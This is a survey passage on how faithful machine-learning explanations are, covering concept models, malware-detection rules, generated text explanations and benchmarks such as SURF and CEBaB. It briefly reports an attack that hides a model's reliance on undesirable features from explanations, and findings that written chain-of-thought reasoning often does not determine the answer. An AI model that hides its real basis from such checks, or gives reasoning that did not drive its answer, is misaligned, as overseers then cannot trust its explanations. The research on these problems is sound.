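*FaCT* describes an image classifier in which both parts of the explanation are exact sums. A sparse autoencoder sits inside the network, and the later layers receive only the activations it rebuilds, so every logit depends entirely on the active dictionary items. The other layers are of a type called B-cos. For an input *x* and weights *w* of length 1, a B-cos neuron with its parameter B set to 2 computes

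output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|

where the cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches the weights. If *x* = (4, 3) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then *w* · *x* is 4.8, the cosine is 0.96, and the output is about 4.6. This equals 0.576 × 4 + 0.768 × 3, so each input contributes about 2.3. The neuron adds no constant, which means that nothing is left over. A chain of such layers also reduces to one set of weights multiplied by the input. Concept contributions therefore add up exactly to the logit, and pixel contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one photograph, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

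The weights in these sums depend on the input, so an input's contribution isn't how much the output would fall without it. If the second input above changes from 3 to 0, the output falls by about 3.2, more than the input's contribution of 2.3. A deletion test is therefore still necessary, and *FaCT* includes one. Removing concepts in order of their contributions reduced the logit and the classifier's accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices.

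Adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by less than three percentage points. The explanations can help with mistakes. When the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", an ordinary heatmap didn't show why, but the concepts showed that a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had raised the logits for both sports. However, the concepts come without names, and naming them remains as hard as before. For example, an automatic method labelled the limbs "flexible".

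In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. They rated the autoencoder's concepts far higher than the network's individual channels. Adding maps of pixel contributions raised the scores of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. That analysis focused on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and a group chosen for its low scores tends to score higher when rated again, even if nothing else changes. The study measured whether volunteers thought they could see a meaning in the concepts and did not test whether they were right.

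De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, also let the model learn its own concepts. With a small set of these, it came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. Its class predictor computes new weights for each picture, so its sums are also exact only for that picture.

### Rules for malware

Malware detectors can avoid the opaque concept predictor, because ordinary software can read many properties directly from a file, such as whether it has a digital signature. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Logically Explainable Malware Detection*, used such properties as inputs to a logic explained network, a neural network whose decisions can be converted into logical rules. They trained it on 600,000 Windows programs from the public EMBER collection and tested it on 200,000 others.

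For each file, the method combines the properties that mattered most into a rule. One rule flagged a program because it had a section with high entropy and no digital signature. Another flagged a program because it had no debugging information and contained a writable, executable section. A security expert found the rules sensible. High entropy suggests packing, and malware can use a writable, executable section to inject code into itself.

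Analysts can also predict some of a rule's mistakes by reading it. For example, the rule about entropy and signatures would flag a harmless installer that is packed and unsigned. But these explanations are still low-level, and no rule can describe behavior such as contacting a control server.

The best version of the network used 1,000 properties and was 92.3% accurate, compared with roughly 93–95% for black-box detectors. It raised false alarms on 6.5% of harmless files, against 4.8% for one of the deep networks. The black-box figures come from other papers, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The loss is mostly a point or two, but a company handles so many files each day that even one extra false alarm per hundred creates a lot of work.

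Short rules have larger drawbacks than these figures suggest. Anthony and colleagues describe the whole detector by joining many single-file rules with "or", and they measured how often the combined rule agrees with the detector. With 25 properties, the full rule agreed on 93% of files but had 42,175 terms. A shortened version, with a few hundred terms at most, agreed on 84%. Using fewer properties also makes the rules shorter, but with only ten, the detector's own accuracy fell to 80%, and it flagged 24% of harmless programs as malware.

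## Where do natural-language explanations come from?

Most classifiers output scores, so explaining their decisions in ordinary language requires a text generator. Some generators learn from reasons that people wrote. Others are language models that make the decision themselves and then explain it, or that reason in writing before they answer. A language model can also put another classifier's attributions into words, or describe what an input does and let a separate classifier make the decision. These methods can produce similar text, but how that text relates to the decision depends on what the generator received and what its training rewarded.

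### Learning from people's sentences

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguished "introspection" from "justification" in *Generating Visual Explanations*. An introspective explanation describes how a network reached its answer, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how visible evidence, such as the bird's red eyes, fits the answer. They chose to generate justifications because non-experts may find them more useful.

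Their generator takes a bird classifier's late-layer activation and predicted species, and writes a sentence word by word. It was trained on photographs with five human descriptions each. Training rewarded it for reproducing people's words and for writing sentences from which a second network could identify the species. Without the second reward, a generator might write that a grebe is a large bird with a white neck and a black back, which also fits a Laysan albatross. The second network was inaccurate, identifying the species from human-written sentences only 22% of the time.

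Neither reward depends on what affected the classifier's score. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the generator could still write "red eye", because people mention red eyes and few other species have them. Hendricks and colleagues also acknowledge that the sentences they trained on were written as descriptions, not reasons. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) reports better results from training on sentences that people wrote as explanations, but those sentences still give people's reasons rather than what affected the classifier's score.

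*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected workers' written reasons for the labels in a text task. The classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained the label "contradiction" by saying that holding a stick means using one's hands.

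Camburu and colleagues tried two designs. In "predict and explain", a network predicts the label from a numerical summary of both sentences, and a generator writes a reason from that summary and the label. This barely affected accuracy (83.96%, compared with 84.01% without explanations), but in a small sample checked by hand, only about 35% of the reasons for correct labels were right. In "explain then predict", one network writes the reason and another predicts the label from the reason alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but 64% of the reasons were right.

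A "right" reason here is one that justifies the label, whether or not the network used it. The difference matters for this task because a network that reads only the second sentence still gets 67% of the labels right. It can use words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which are common in contradictions. In the first design, the label could depend on such a word while the generator writes a sensible but unrelated reason. In the second, the label has to be predicted from the text, much as a bottleneck model predicts it from concepts. But the text can also leak the label. A network can predict the label from people's explanations alone with 96.8% accuracy, and some of that accuracy may come from phrasing, such as "implies", rather than from the reason itself.

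Hospitals already have many written explanations of diagnoses. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, searched 227,827 radiology reports for sentences in which a radiologist explained a diagnosis, using phrases such as "compatible with" to find them. They extracted 38,003 of these sentences and trained explanation generators on them. No similar collection existed for malware, so Saqib, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *MalGPT*, analysed program files by hand and wrote the explanations themselves.

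Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, object that this kind of training assumes the classifier reasons as the human did. The assumption fails most clearly when the classifier is wrong, because radiologists don't write reasons for diagnoses they didn't make. Their generator needs only five human explanations per diagnosis, as examples of style. During training, another network turns each generated explanation into an image, which the classifier then processes. The generator does well if the classifier's activations and prediction for that image are like those for the original x-ray.

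This connects the text to the classifier, but only loosely, because activations also reflect features of the x-ray that had no effect on the diagnosis. In a deletion test, hiding the regions that the text referred to changed the classifier's decision at most 95.7% of the time. The figure was 97.6% for a generator trained entirely on human explanations, so the extra training gave no advantage on that test.

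### Models that explain themselves

When a language model is the classifier, it can also write the explanation. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a two-pass system. In the first pass, the model decides whether there is an attack. In the second, the same model receives the input and the fixed label, copies the parts of the input that support the label, and proposes one edit that should reverse it.

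An explanation generated in a second pass, after the classifier has made its decision, can't have influenced that decision. The second pass has no record of the first pass's computation, so it works from the input and the label, as a different model would. The evidence it copies from the input is still useful because researchers can test it by running the classifier on that evidence alone or on the rest of the input.

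A model can instead reason in writing before it answers. If *x* is the input, *t* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the model produces them with probability

*p*(*t*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*t* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*)

The last term contains both *x* and *t*, so the answer can depend on the reasoning but also directly on the input. In Camburu and colleagues' "explain then predict" design, that term is *p*(*y* | *t*), so the input can affect the answer only through *t*. When the input can also affect the answer directly, only experiments can show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that reasoning which omits an influence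 may be incomplete rather than false.

Microsoft's Project Ire is a malware classifier of this general type. It takes a program apart, collects evidence and reaches a verdict. In early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious, and it flagged 83% of all the malicious files. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system can check the claims in its report against a log of the evidence. This should catch invented claims about the file, but it doesn't establish which of the true claims decided the verdict.

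### Putting attributions into words

One way to keep a language model from inventing reasons for a classifier's decision is to give it an existing explanation to put into words. The tool in *EvalxNLP* (2025) uses a language model only to describe attribution scores, not to generate its own explanation of the decision.

Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, built a system of this kind for malware. Their classifier is LightGBM, a large set of decision trees that uses 2,381 measurements of each file. SHAP gives every measurement a score, and software adds up the scores in nine groups. These were the five largest totals for one malicious file:

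| Group | Towards "malware" | Towards "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings (readable text in the file) | 9.18 | −0.92 | 8.26 |
| Byte frequencies | 4.06 | −0.74 | 3.32 |
| Byte entropy | 2.68 | −0.44 | 2.24 |
| Data directories | 1.59 | −0.02 | 1.57 |
| Header | 1.47 | −0.11 | 1.36 |

Gravereaux and Islam turned results like these into reference explanations for 1,000 files and trained TinyLlama, a small language model, to write similar ones. For a new file, TinyLlama receives the classifier's score, the verdict and the top five groups.

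Some information is lost before TinyLlama writes anything. An analyst would want to know which string measurements mattered, but the total for strings doesn't show this because it combines 104 of them, including the number of web addresses and the average string length.

Writing the explanation introduces further errors. TinyLlama's sample explanation for a harmless file lists feature 655, a header measurement, among those that raised the malware score, but then describes the same feature as having a low entropy of 3.58, which may indicate clean content. TinyLlama probably copied that number from the total for byte frequencies in the same explanation, which is −3.5821.

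In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) examined 100 explanations that a language model had written from SHAP values, each covering four features. An automatic check found that 30 of them gave the wrong rank, direction or value for at least one feature. One said that weekend drinking improved a student's chance of passing an exam, although its SHAP value was negative. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the possibility that language models reverse values that seem counterintuitive. The count of 30 is probably high for that model, because He and Martens deliberately started from the worst of four runs. Repeated checking and rewriting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced it to three.

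Their check doesn't cover reasons that the language model adds. One explanation correctly states that a student's past failures lowered the predicted chance of passing, then adds that failures indicate low engagement with school. The SHAP values contain nothing about engagement, so this is the language model's guess. He and Martens also assume that the SHAP values are correct, but even a perfect translation would contain any fault in them, such as credit split between duplicate measurements.

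### Describing the file instead

The language model in *What Malware Actually Does* receives no attributions, and its information about the program differs from the classifier's. It gets the names of the processes, files, registry keys (Windows settings), network addresses and system functions involved, while the classifier gets 55 numbers calculated from counts of these items and of the links between them.

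One of the programs it analysed was njRAT, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The program started two processes with the names of ordinary Windows components, accessed 461 registry keys and connected to an outside address on port 777. The language model's report named code injection into other processes as the main sign of danger. The analysis also identified the connection as a signal to a control server.

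Even if all of this is true, the classifier never received an address, a port or the name of a process. It would have given the program the same score if the connection had gone to one of Microsoft's servers, because the counts would be the same. *What Malware Actually Does* overstates what the reports cover when it describes it as the evidence that the classifier "acted on". Across all files, the most important input to one of the three tree-based models was the number of links between processes and system functions, followed by the number of registry reads. A true explanation of the njRAT verdict might be only that the program made many system calls.

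It might also make the classifier look worse, because all the malicious files came from one collection and the harmless ones from four other sources. The paper acknowledges that this may partly explain the differences in behaviour.

### One file, two explanations

Suppose the njRAT file also went through Gravereaux and Islam's system and received the totals in the table above, which really belong to another file. The two systems might then produce sentences like these:

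| Sentence | What would make it false | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Strings raised the malware score the most." | The language model misread the totals, or SHAP misjudged the classifier | Which strings mattered, and what the program does |
| "The strings suggest hidden commands." | The file contains no such strings | Whether hidden commands affected the score |
| "The program connected to an outside address on port 777." | The program made no such connection | Whether the connection affected the score |
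| "The address belongs to a control server." | The address has some other purpose | Whether the classifier could tell |

Only the first sentence is about the decision, while the others, including the one that came from the attribution system, are about the input. An analyst could confirm all of these statements about the input and still not know why the classifier flagged the file.

The behaviour report puts a verdict next to a list of suspicious actions, and most readers will assume that the classifier based its verdict on those actions. The explanation "The classifier flagged this file because it contacted a control server" is false here, even though the file is malware and did contact one.

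This matters to someone deciding whether to trust the next verdict, rather than just looking for an address to block, because a classifier that counts system calls will also flag harmless programs that make many of them.

Published tests often use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with something other than the classifier. For He and Martens, it means agreement with the SHAP values. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a malware detector that retrieves similar code. The paper splits the detector's explanations into separate claims about behaviour and checks them against the program. In an audit against source code, 2.1% of the claims were unfounded. That is an impressive result for text about the input, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to the decision. Most of the checks in *What Malware Actually Does* don't measure it either, such as whether a report mentions network activity when there was some.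 Twenty reports passed an average of 4.4 out of five checks.

### Comparing text with text

Researchers often grade generated explanations by how closely they match a reference text. Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025) graded summaries of malware behaviour this way in *MaLAware*. Their tool runs a program in a sandbox (an isolated test computer), strips irrelevant details from the log and has a language model summarise the rest. They tested five language models against reference summaries they had written for 133 malware samples. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.39 on ROUGE-1 and 0.64 on BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match.

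ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated text shares with a reference text. For example, the reference "The malware contacts a control server and encrypts documents" has nine words. The sentence "The malware contacts a control server but never encrypts documents" contains eight of them, for a recall of 0.89, although it is wrong about the encryption. "This program takes remote orders and scrambles files" is roughly right but shares only "and", for a recall of 0.11. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and BLEU measures how much of the generated text appears in the reference.

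BERTScore handles paraphrases better. It represents each word in context as a list of numbers and compares those lists, so "scrambles" can get some credit for "encrypts". But one wrong word in a long text still lowers the score only slightly. Kayser and colleagues point out that a wrong location can make an x-ray explanation clinically wrong while hardly affecting its score. A clinician rated three generators' explanations of 50 x-rays, and the generator with the highest BERTScore got the lowest average rating. The BERTScores differed by less than one point out of 100, so their ranking means little, but a researcher also couldn't tell from them which generator the clinician preferred.

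Camburu and colleagues built a "predict and explain" generator whose explanations had a BLEU score of 22.4 out of 100, almost the same as the 22.5 for one person's explanations compared with other people's. Yet about two-thirds of the generator's explanations were wrong. The researchers concluded that BLEU was unreliable for their task and graded explanations by hand instead.

ROUGE and BERTScore compare two texts and don't involve the classifier, so a more accurate measure of similarity wouldn't solve the problem. MaLAware produces its summaries without a classifier, so there is no decision for them to be faithful to. A company could attach them to any detector's alerts, and the scores would be the same whether that detector relied on network traffic, packing or the file's size.

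Gravereaux and Islam's reference explanations are at least about the classifier's decision, because they come from SHAP values. But a generated explanation that says "benign" instead of "malware" can differ from its reference by only that word and mean the opposite. Their best model had a BLEU score of 0.017 and a semantic similarity of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match for both, and neither score measures how often the model got the direction of an effect wrong.

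Similarity to a reference doesn't measure usefulness either, because the comparison doesn't require anyone to use the text. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with explanations of energy forecasts, written from SHAP values by a method that had scored above 4 out of 5 for text quality in earlier work. Language models stood in for readers on five tasks, such as judging how large a forecast's error was. The explanations made the models more confident but didn't improve their accuracy on any of the tasks.

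## Are concept explanations more faithful than attributions?

Some tests of explanations involve the classifier, unlike comparisons with a reference text. Researchers have developed these tests mostly for attributions and concepts, and the results bear on the claim that concepts reflect what the classifier computed more faithfully than heatmaps do. None is conclusive, because nobody has a correct explanation of an ordinary trained network to check against, and researchers have seldom applied the same test to both kinds of explanation.

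### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most common way to measure faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes what the explanation calls important and measures how far the output changes. For a heatmap, software blanks out the pixels from highest to lowest attribution and plots the class's probability. The score is the area under this curve, and a lower score is better. If the probability of "zebra" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels disappears, the area is 0.2. With a poor heatmap that ranks the sky above the zebra, the probability might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for an area of 0.66. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

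Randomisation checks replace either the network's weights or the explanation with random numbers. Randomising the weights should change the heatmap, and randomising the explanation should worsen its faithfulness score.

Some researchers test explanations on data built so that the correct explanation is known in advance, as Kim and colleagues did with captions and Nicolson and colleagues did with coloured shapes. Others use a surrogate, a simple rule that predicts the classifier's output from the explanation alone. The further the surrogate's predictions are from the classifier's output, the less of the computation the explanation has captured.

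### Heatmaps under test

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking a network's heatmaps by randomising its weights. If a map still outlines the zebra after randomisation, it must be following the picture's edges rather than anything the network learned. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) lists this among several checks that exposed problems in attribution methods despite their good results on deletion tests. Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can change along with the weights and still be wrong.

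Deletion tests are flawed because they create unrealistic inputs. If the zebra probability drops after a black patch covers the animal's flank, the cause may be the missing stripes or the strange patch. Overwriting a program's code with zeros likewise produces a file that no compiler would make. Attribution methods that alter the input have the same flaw. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features from the explanation by changing the model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

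Planting the answer in the data avoids this problem, but a network may not learn what its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy without using the objects in the centre. They therefore set a second network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used.

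This network names the most common of several colours in a picture. To detect orange, with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, it computes

ReLU(*r* + *g* + *b* − 2)

where *r*, *g* and *b* are each 1 if that value matches exactly and 0 if it doesn't. An orange pixel gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel with only two matching values gives 0. Later layers add up the results, so every orange pixel counts equally towards "orange". Once softmax turns the totals into probabilities, pixels of the rival colours count against it.

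Zhang and colleagues scored each attribution method on how much of its attribution fell on relevant pixels and how fully it covered those pixels, with a pass mark of 0.5 out of 1. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour (20, 20, 20) but failed with black (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the relevant pixels but often marked evidence for the colour as evidence against it, or the reverse. Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence after an adjustment for its coarse maps.

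The same set-up can test the deletion test. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, to imitate a trained network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by their insertion and deletion scores and compared these rankings with the one based on the known answer:

| Test | Rank correlation without unpredictable channels | Rank correlation with them |
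|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

With the unpredictable channels, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to which methods were right. The drop may be smaller or larger in trained networks, which a hand-built network imitates only crudely. But even without those channels, the insertion ranking was only a moderate guide, so a small lead on insertion or deletion scores is poor evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

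### What attributions can't guarantee

Some limits on attributions are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method's attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. With a linear method, if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

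A one-input example shows the difficulty. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*, and let *g*(*x*) rise from 0 to 4 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then fall to 2 as *x* goes from 1 to 2. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both functions go from 0 to 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 for *x* in both cases. But a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which will happen.

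Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this difficulty applies generally to models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Without further assumptions, complete and linear methods aren't guaranteed to beat random guessing on whether increasing an input would raise the output, or whether the output is sensitive to that input at all. A Shapley value near zero therefore doesn't reliably show that an input has no effect, though a clinical-trial study they cite used such values to conclude that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

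The plain gradient does better on this question when the change is very small. At *x* = 2 it is 1 for *f* and −2 for *g*, so its sign gives the right direction for both.

A guarantee that fails for some possible networks may still hold for most of the networks that people train. *AttributionLab* gives this some support, because integrated gradients found the relevant pixels when it had the right baseline. But that experiment tested which pixels the network used, not what would happen if they changed. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

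They propose choosing a specific question and answering it by running the model many times. To learn whether a malware detector relies on slack bytes, for example, an engineer could replace them with slack bytes from other programs and rerun the detector. The program would still work because it doesn't use those bytes, so the altered files would be more realistic than those in most deletion tests. This method answers only one question at a time, but it measures the classifier's output directly.

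*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two clues nearly always occur together in malware. Training can then produce two equally accurate detectors, each relying mainly on a different clue. No single ranking of the clues is faithful to both detectors, so an explanation can stay the same when one detector replaces the other, and still be faithful, only if it leaves the two clues unranked. This matters to a company that retrains its detector often and expects stable explanations, but it doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of a single fixed detector.

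Neither result gives concepts an obvious advantage, because neither argument depends on the inputs being pixels. Concepts such as "striped" and "mane" are correlated too. A method that scores concepts with integrated gradients or Shapley values can also have the problem that *f* and *g* illustrate, unless only linear steps follow the layer it explains.

### Adding up the concepts

The fullest test of discovered concepts comes from Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026). They also distrust deletion tests for concepts, because setting a concept's strength to zero may disturb other concepts and may leave an activation that no real picture produces. Their measure, SURF, uses a surrogate instead of deleting concepts.

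An explanation of this kind gives each concept a strength in the picture and an importance for the class. SURF's surrogate multiplies the two and adds up the results:

predicted logit = Σₖ importanceₖ × strengthₖ

Suppose two concepts have strengths of 1.5 and 0.2 in a photograph, and their importances for "zebra" are 2 and 1. The surrogate then predicts a logit of 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2. If the classifier's logit is 5.0, the error is 1.8. SURF averages this error over all classes and many pictures. It also turns the predicted logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences from the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives "zebra" 95% and "horse" 5%, and the surrogate gives 60% and 40%, the probability error is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst.

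Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be no more complicated than the calculation a reader could do mentally with the explanation. If a second network is needed to get from the concepts to the answer, the reader still doesn't know how the classifier reached that answer.

They compared SURF with two earlier measures in a randomisation check. One came from the paper that introduced ICE, the method that factorises activations. The other came from ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that preserve the classifier's accuracy and ranks them with Shapley values. The test began with an exact explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's own final layer. Kumar and Ahuja then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. These are the probability errors that each measure reported:

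| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure runs the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network without using the importance scores, so errors in those scores don't affect the result. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation, and the entirely random explanation got the best score.

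These are serious faults in the earlier measures, but the check is easier for SURF to pass because its surrogate has the same form as a linear final layer, which guarantees the exact explanation a perfect score. Passing shows that SURF responds to errors in every part of an explanation, but not that adding up the parts is the only fair way to interpret it.

### Seven methods on one scale

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained to sort Caltech-101 photographs into 101 classes. Each method could use five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only method in the table not introduced earlier, finds concepts with a technique related to PCA.

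| Method | Average logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's surrogate usually picked the right class, but its probability error was almost as high as that of an entirely random explanation. This could happen if the classifier was 95% sure of the right class, while the surrogate gave that class 7% and spread the rest over the other hundred. A reader would learn which class came first but not why the classifier was so confident. A report of "90% agreement" can therefore be very misleading.

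The sparse autoencoder did best, but its lead wasn't consistent. On VGG11, an older image network, it still had the lowest probability error, but that error was 0.567, and its surrogate picked the classifier's top class only 62.4% of the time. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the predictions and the autoencoder 81.9%. On age estimation, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average.

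As more concepts were allowed, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. With many concepts, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues had reported the opposite order from a deletion test, so which method ranks higher can depend on the test.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, which is too strong if it means that the classifier doesn't use the concepts. Most of the methods find concepts for a class using only pictures of that class, but SURF also tests them on pictures of the other hundred classes. The sparse autoencoder shares its 505 concepts across all classes, which gives it an advantage in this test. SURF also leaves out the remainder that MCD reports alongside its concepts, because a reader can't interpret it.

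Some methods' importance scores also weren't designed as weights in a sum. CRAFT's Sobol indices, for example, aren't in the same units as logits. A concept can account for much of a logit's variation even if multiplying the concept's strength by its index predicts the logit poorly. But readers who see a list of concepts with importance scores may well assume that the concepts add up to the decision, and SURF shows how wrong that assumption can be.

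The benchmark covers only the final layer, where a sum over concepts can in principle be exact. In earlier layers, concepts may interact, so a faithful explanation might not be a sum. SURF can't yet assess such explanations.

### Changing one thing in a text

Text allows a more direct test, because a person can rewrite a passage to change only one concept. For example, if a restaurant review praises the lobster and complains about the waiter, the rewritten version can call the lobster terrible but keep the complaint. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions is the effect of food quality on that decision. Both versions are ordinary reviews, so the test avoids the strange inputs that deletion creates.

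*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of this kind. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what they said about food, service, ambience or noise, which produced 15,089 texts in total. The paper trains classifiers to predict the reviewer's overall rating, from one to five stars, and measures how far each explanation's estimate of a concept's effect is from the real change in the classifier's output.

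An explanation can be faithful to a classifier without being right about the world. When the service described in the reviews changed from bad to good, people's ratings of the reviews rose by 0.98 stars on average, but one classifier's rose by 1.42. A faithful explanation of that classifier has to give the effect as 1.42, even though 0.98 is the better estimate of how much service matters to people.

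Most of the concept methods, including versions of TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review with the desired combination of aspects, such as bad food and good service, and subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the other one. It doesn't use the classifier's internals. Only two other methods matched the best result on any measure. One of them, INLP, removes a concept from the activations and reruns the rest of the network, so like the baseline it measures the classifier's output after a change.

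The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. The baseline uses information about which aspect changed and whether it went from bad to good or from bad to unmentioned, while TCAV measures only a general sensitivity to the concept. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this extra information gives methods an advantage. The result is still sobering, because short reviews with four concepts ought to be an easy case.

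Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERTy* that people's edits only approximate what the text would have been if the concept had been different. Their benchmark generates texts from an explicit causal model. Software sets concepts, such as a job applicant's education and experience, according to stated rules, and a language model writes the text. To change one concept, the software keeps all the random choices fixed, updates any concepts that depend on the changed one, and has the language model write the text again. The three datasets cover disease detection, job applications and workplace violence.

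Toker and colleagues also introduced order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation ranks two changes correctly. If changing experience moves a class's probability by 0.30 and changing age moves it by 0.10, an explanation that scores them 5 and 2 has the right order, even though its scores aren't probabilities. This check is fairer to methods whose scores have no fixed units, a problem SURF doesn't solve.

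Across five models, the best methods overall were again ones that match a text with similar texts and compare the model's outputs, though there was still much room for improvement. The texts are artificial, so results on real job applications could differ. Still, the results on both benchmarks support observing the classifier's behaviour over reading importance from a direction in its activations, which fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model repeatedly. The benchmarks show that many concept explanations are inaccurate, but neither included heatmaps or word-level attributions, so they don't show whether attributions are better.

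### Readable and faithful concepts

Concepts could still have an advantage if those that people find easy to understand also affected the output most. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for this link in small language models, which are classifiers with very many classes because they choose each next token from a vocabulary.

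To measure faithfulness, they removed a concept from an activation and recorded the change in output. If *h* is the activation and *v* the concept's direction, the altered activation is

*h*′ = *h* − [(*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*)] *v*

With *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the concept's strength is *v* · *h* = 2. Removing the concept gives *h*′ = *h* − 2*v* = (0.8, −0.6), where its strength is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This is the smallest change that removes the concept, but there may be no real text that produces *h*′.

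A concept's readability can be measured by the similarity in meaning among the tokens that activate it most, or among the tokens it makes more likely in the output. The best versions of this measure agreed well with human ratings.

Readability and faithfulness were only weakly correlated (between 0 and 0.3). Li and colleagues expected this, since the measures are meant to capture different properties. A clear concept such as "points of the compass" isn't much more likely than an obscure one to have a large effect on the output, so a method that shows only the clearest concepts may leave out important ones.

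The measures of faithfulness also correlated only moderately with one another, at about 0.5 on average. They differed in how they altered the activation and which change in output they recorded. Li and colleagues discarded one because its results varied too much between samples of text. Since these variations on a single test disagree this much, a method's score on just one of them is weak evidence of its faithfulness.

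### Why the published numbers don't compare

Most papers test heatmaps and concepts in different ways, so their scores are not directly comparable. For heatmaps, researchers usually blank out individual pixels and record the class probability. Among concept methods, ACE covers whole segments in grey and records accuracy, MCD fills the gaps with plausible content, and CRAFT sets a concept's strength to zero and records the logit. A 20-point drop can therefore mean different things in different papers, even if they use the same network and images.

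Surrogates don't provide a common scale either. Because integrated gradients is complete, a surrogate that sums its heatmap and adds the baseline's logit reproduces the classifier's logit with no error. This wouldn't make the heatmap more faithful than a sparse autoencoder's concepts. Integrated gradients calculates new scores for each picture so that they add up to the correct total, while SURF requires one set of importances to work for all pictures. As with *f* and *g*, a correct total can also hide opposite behaviour.

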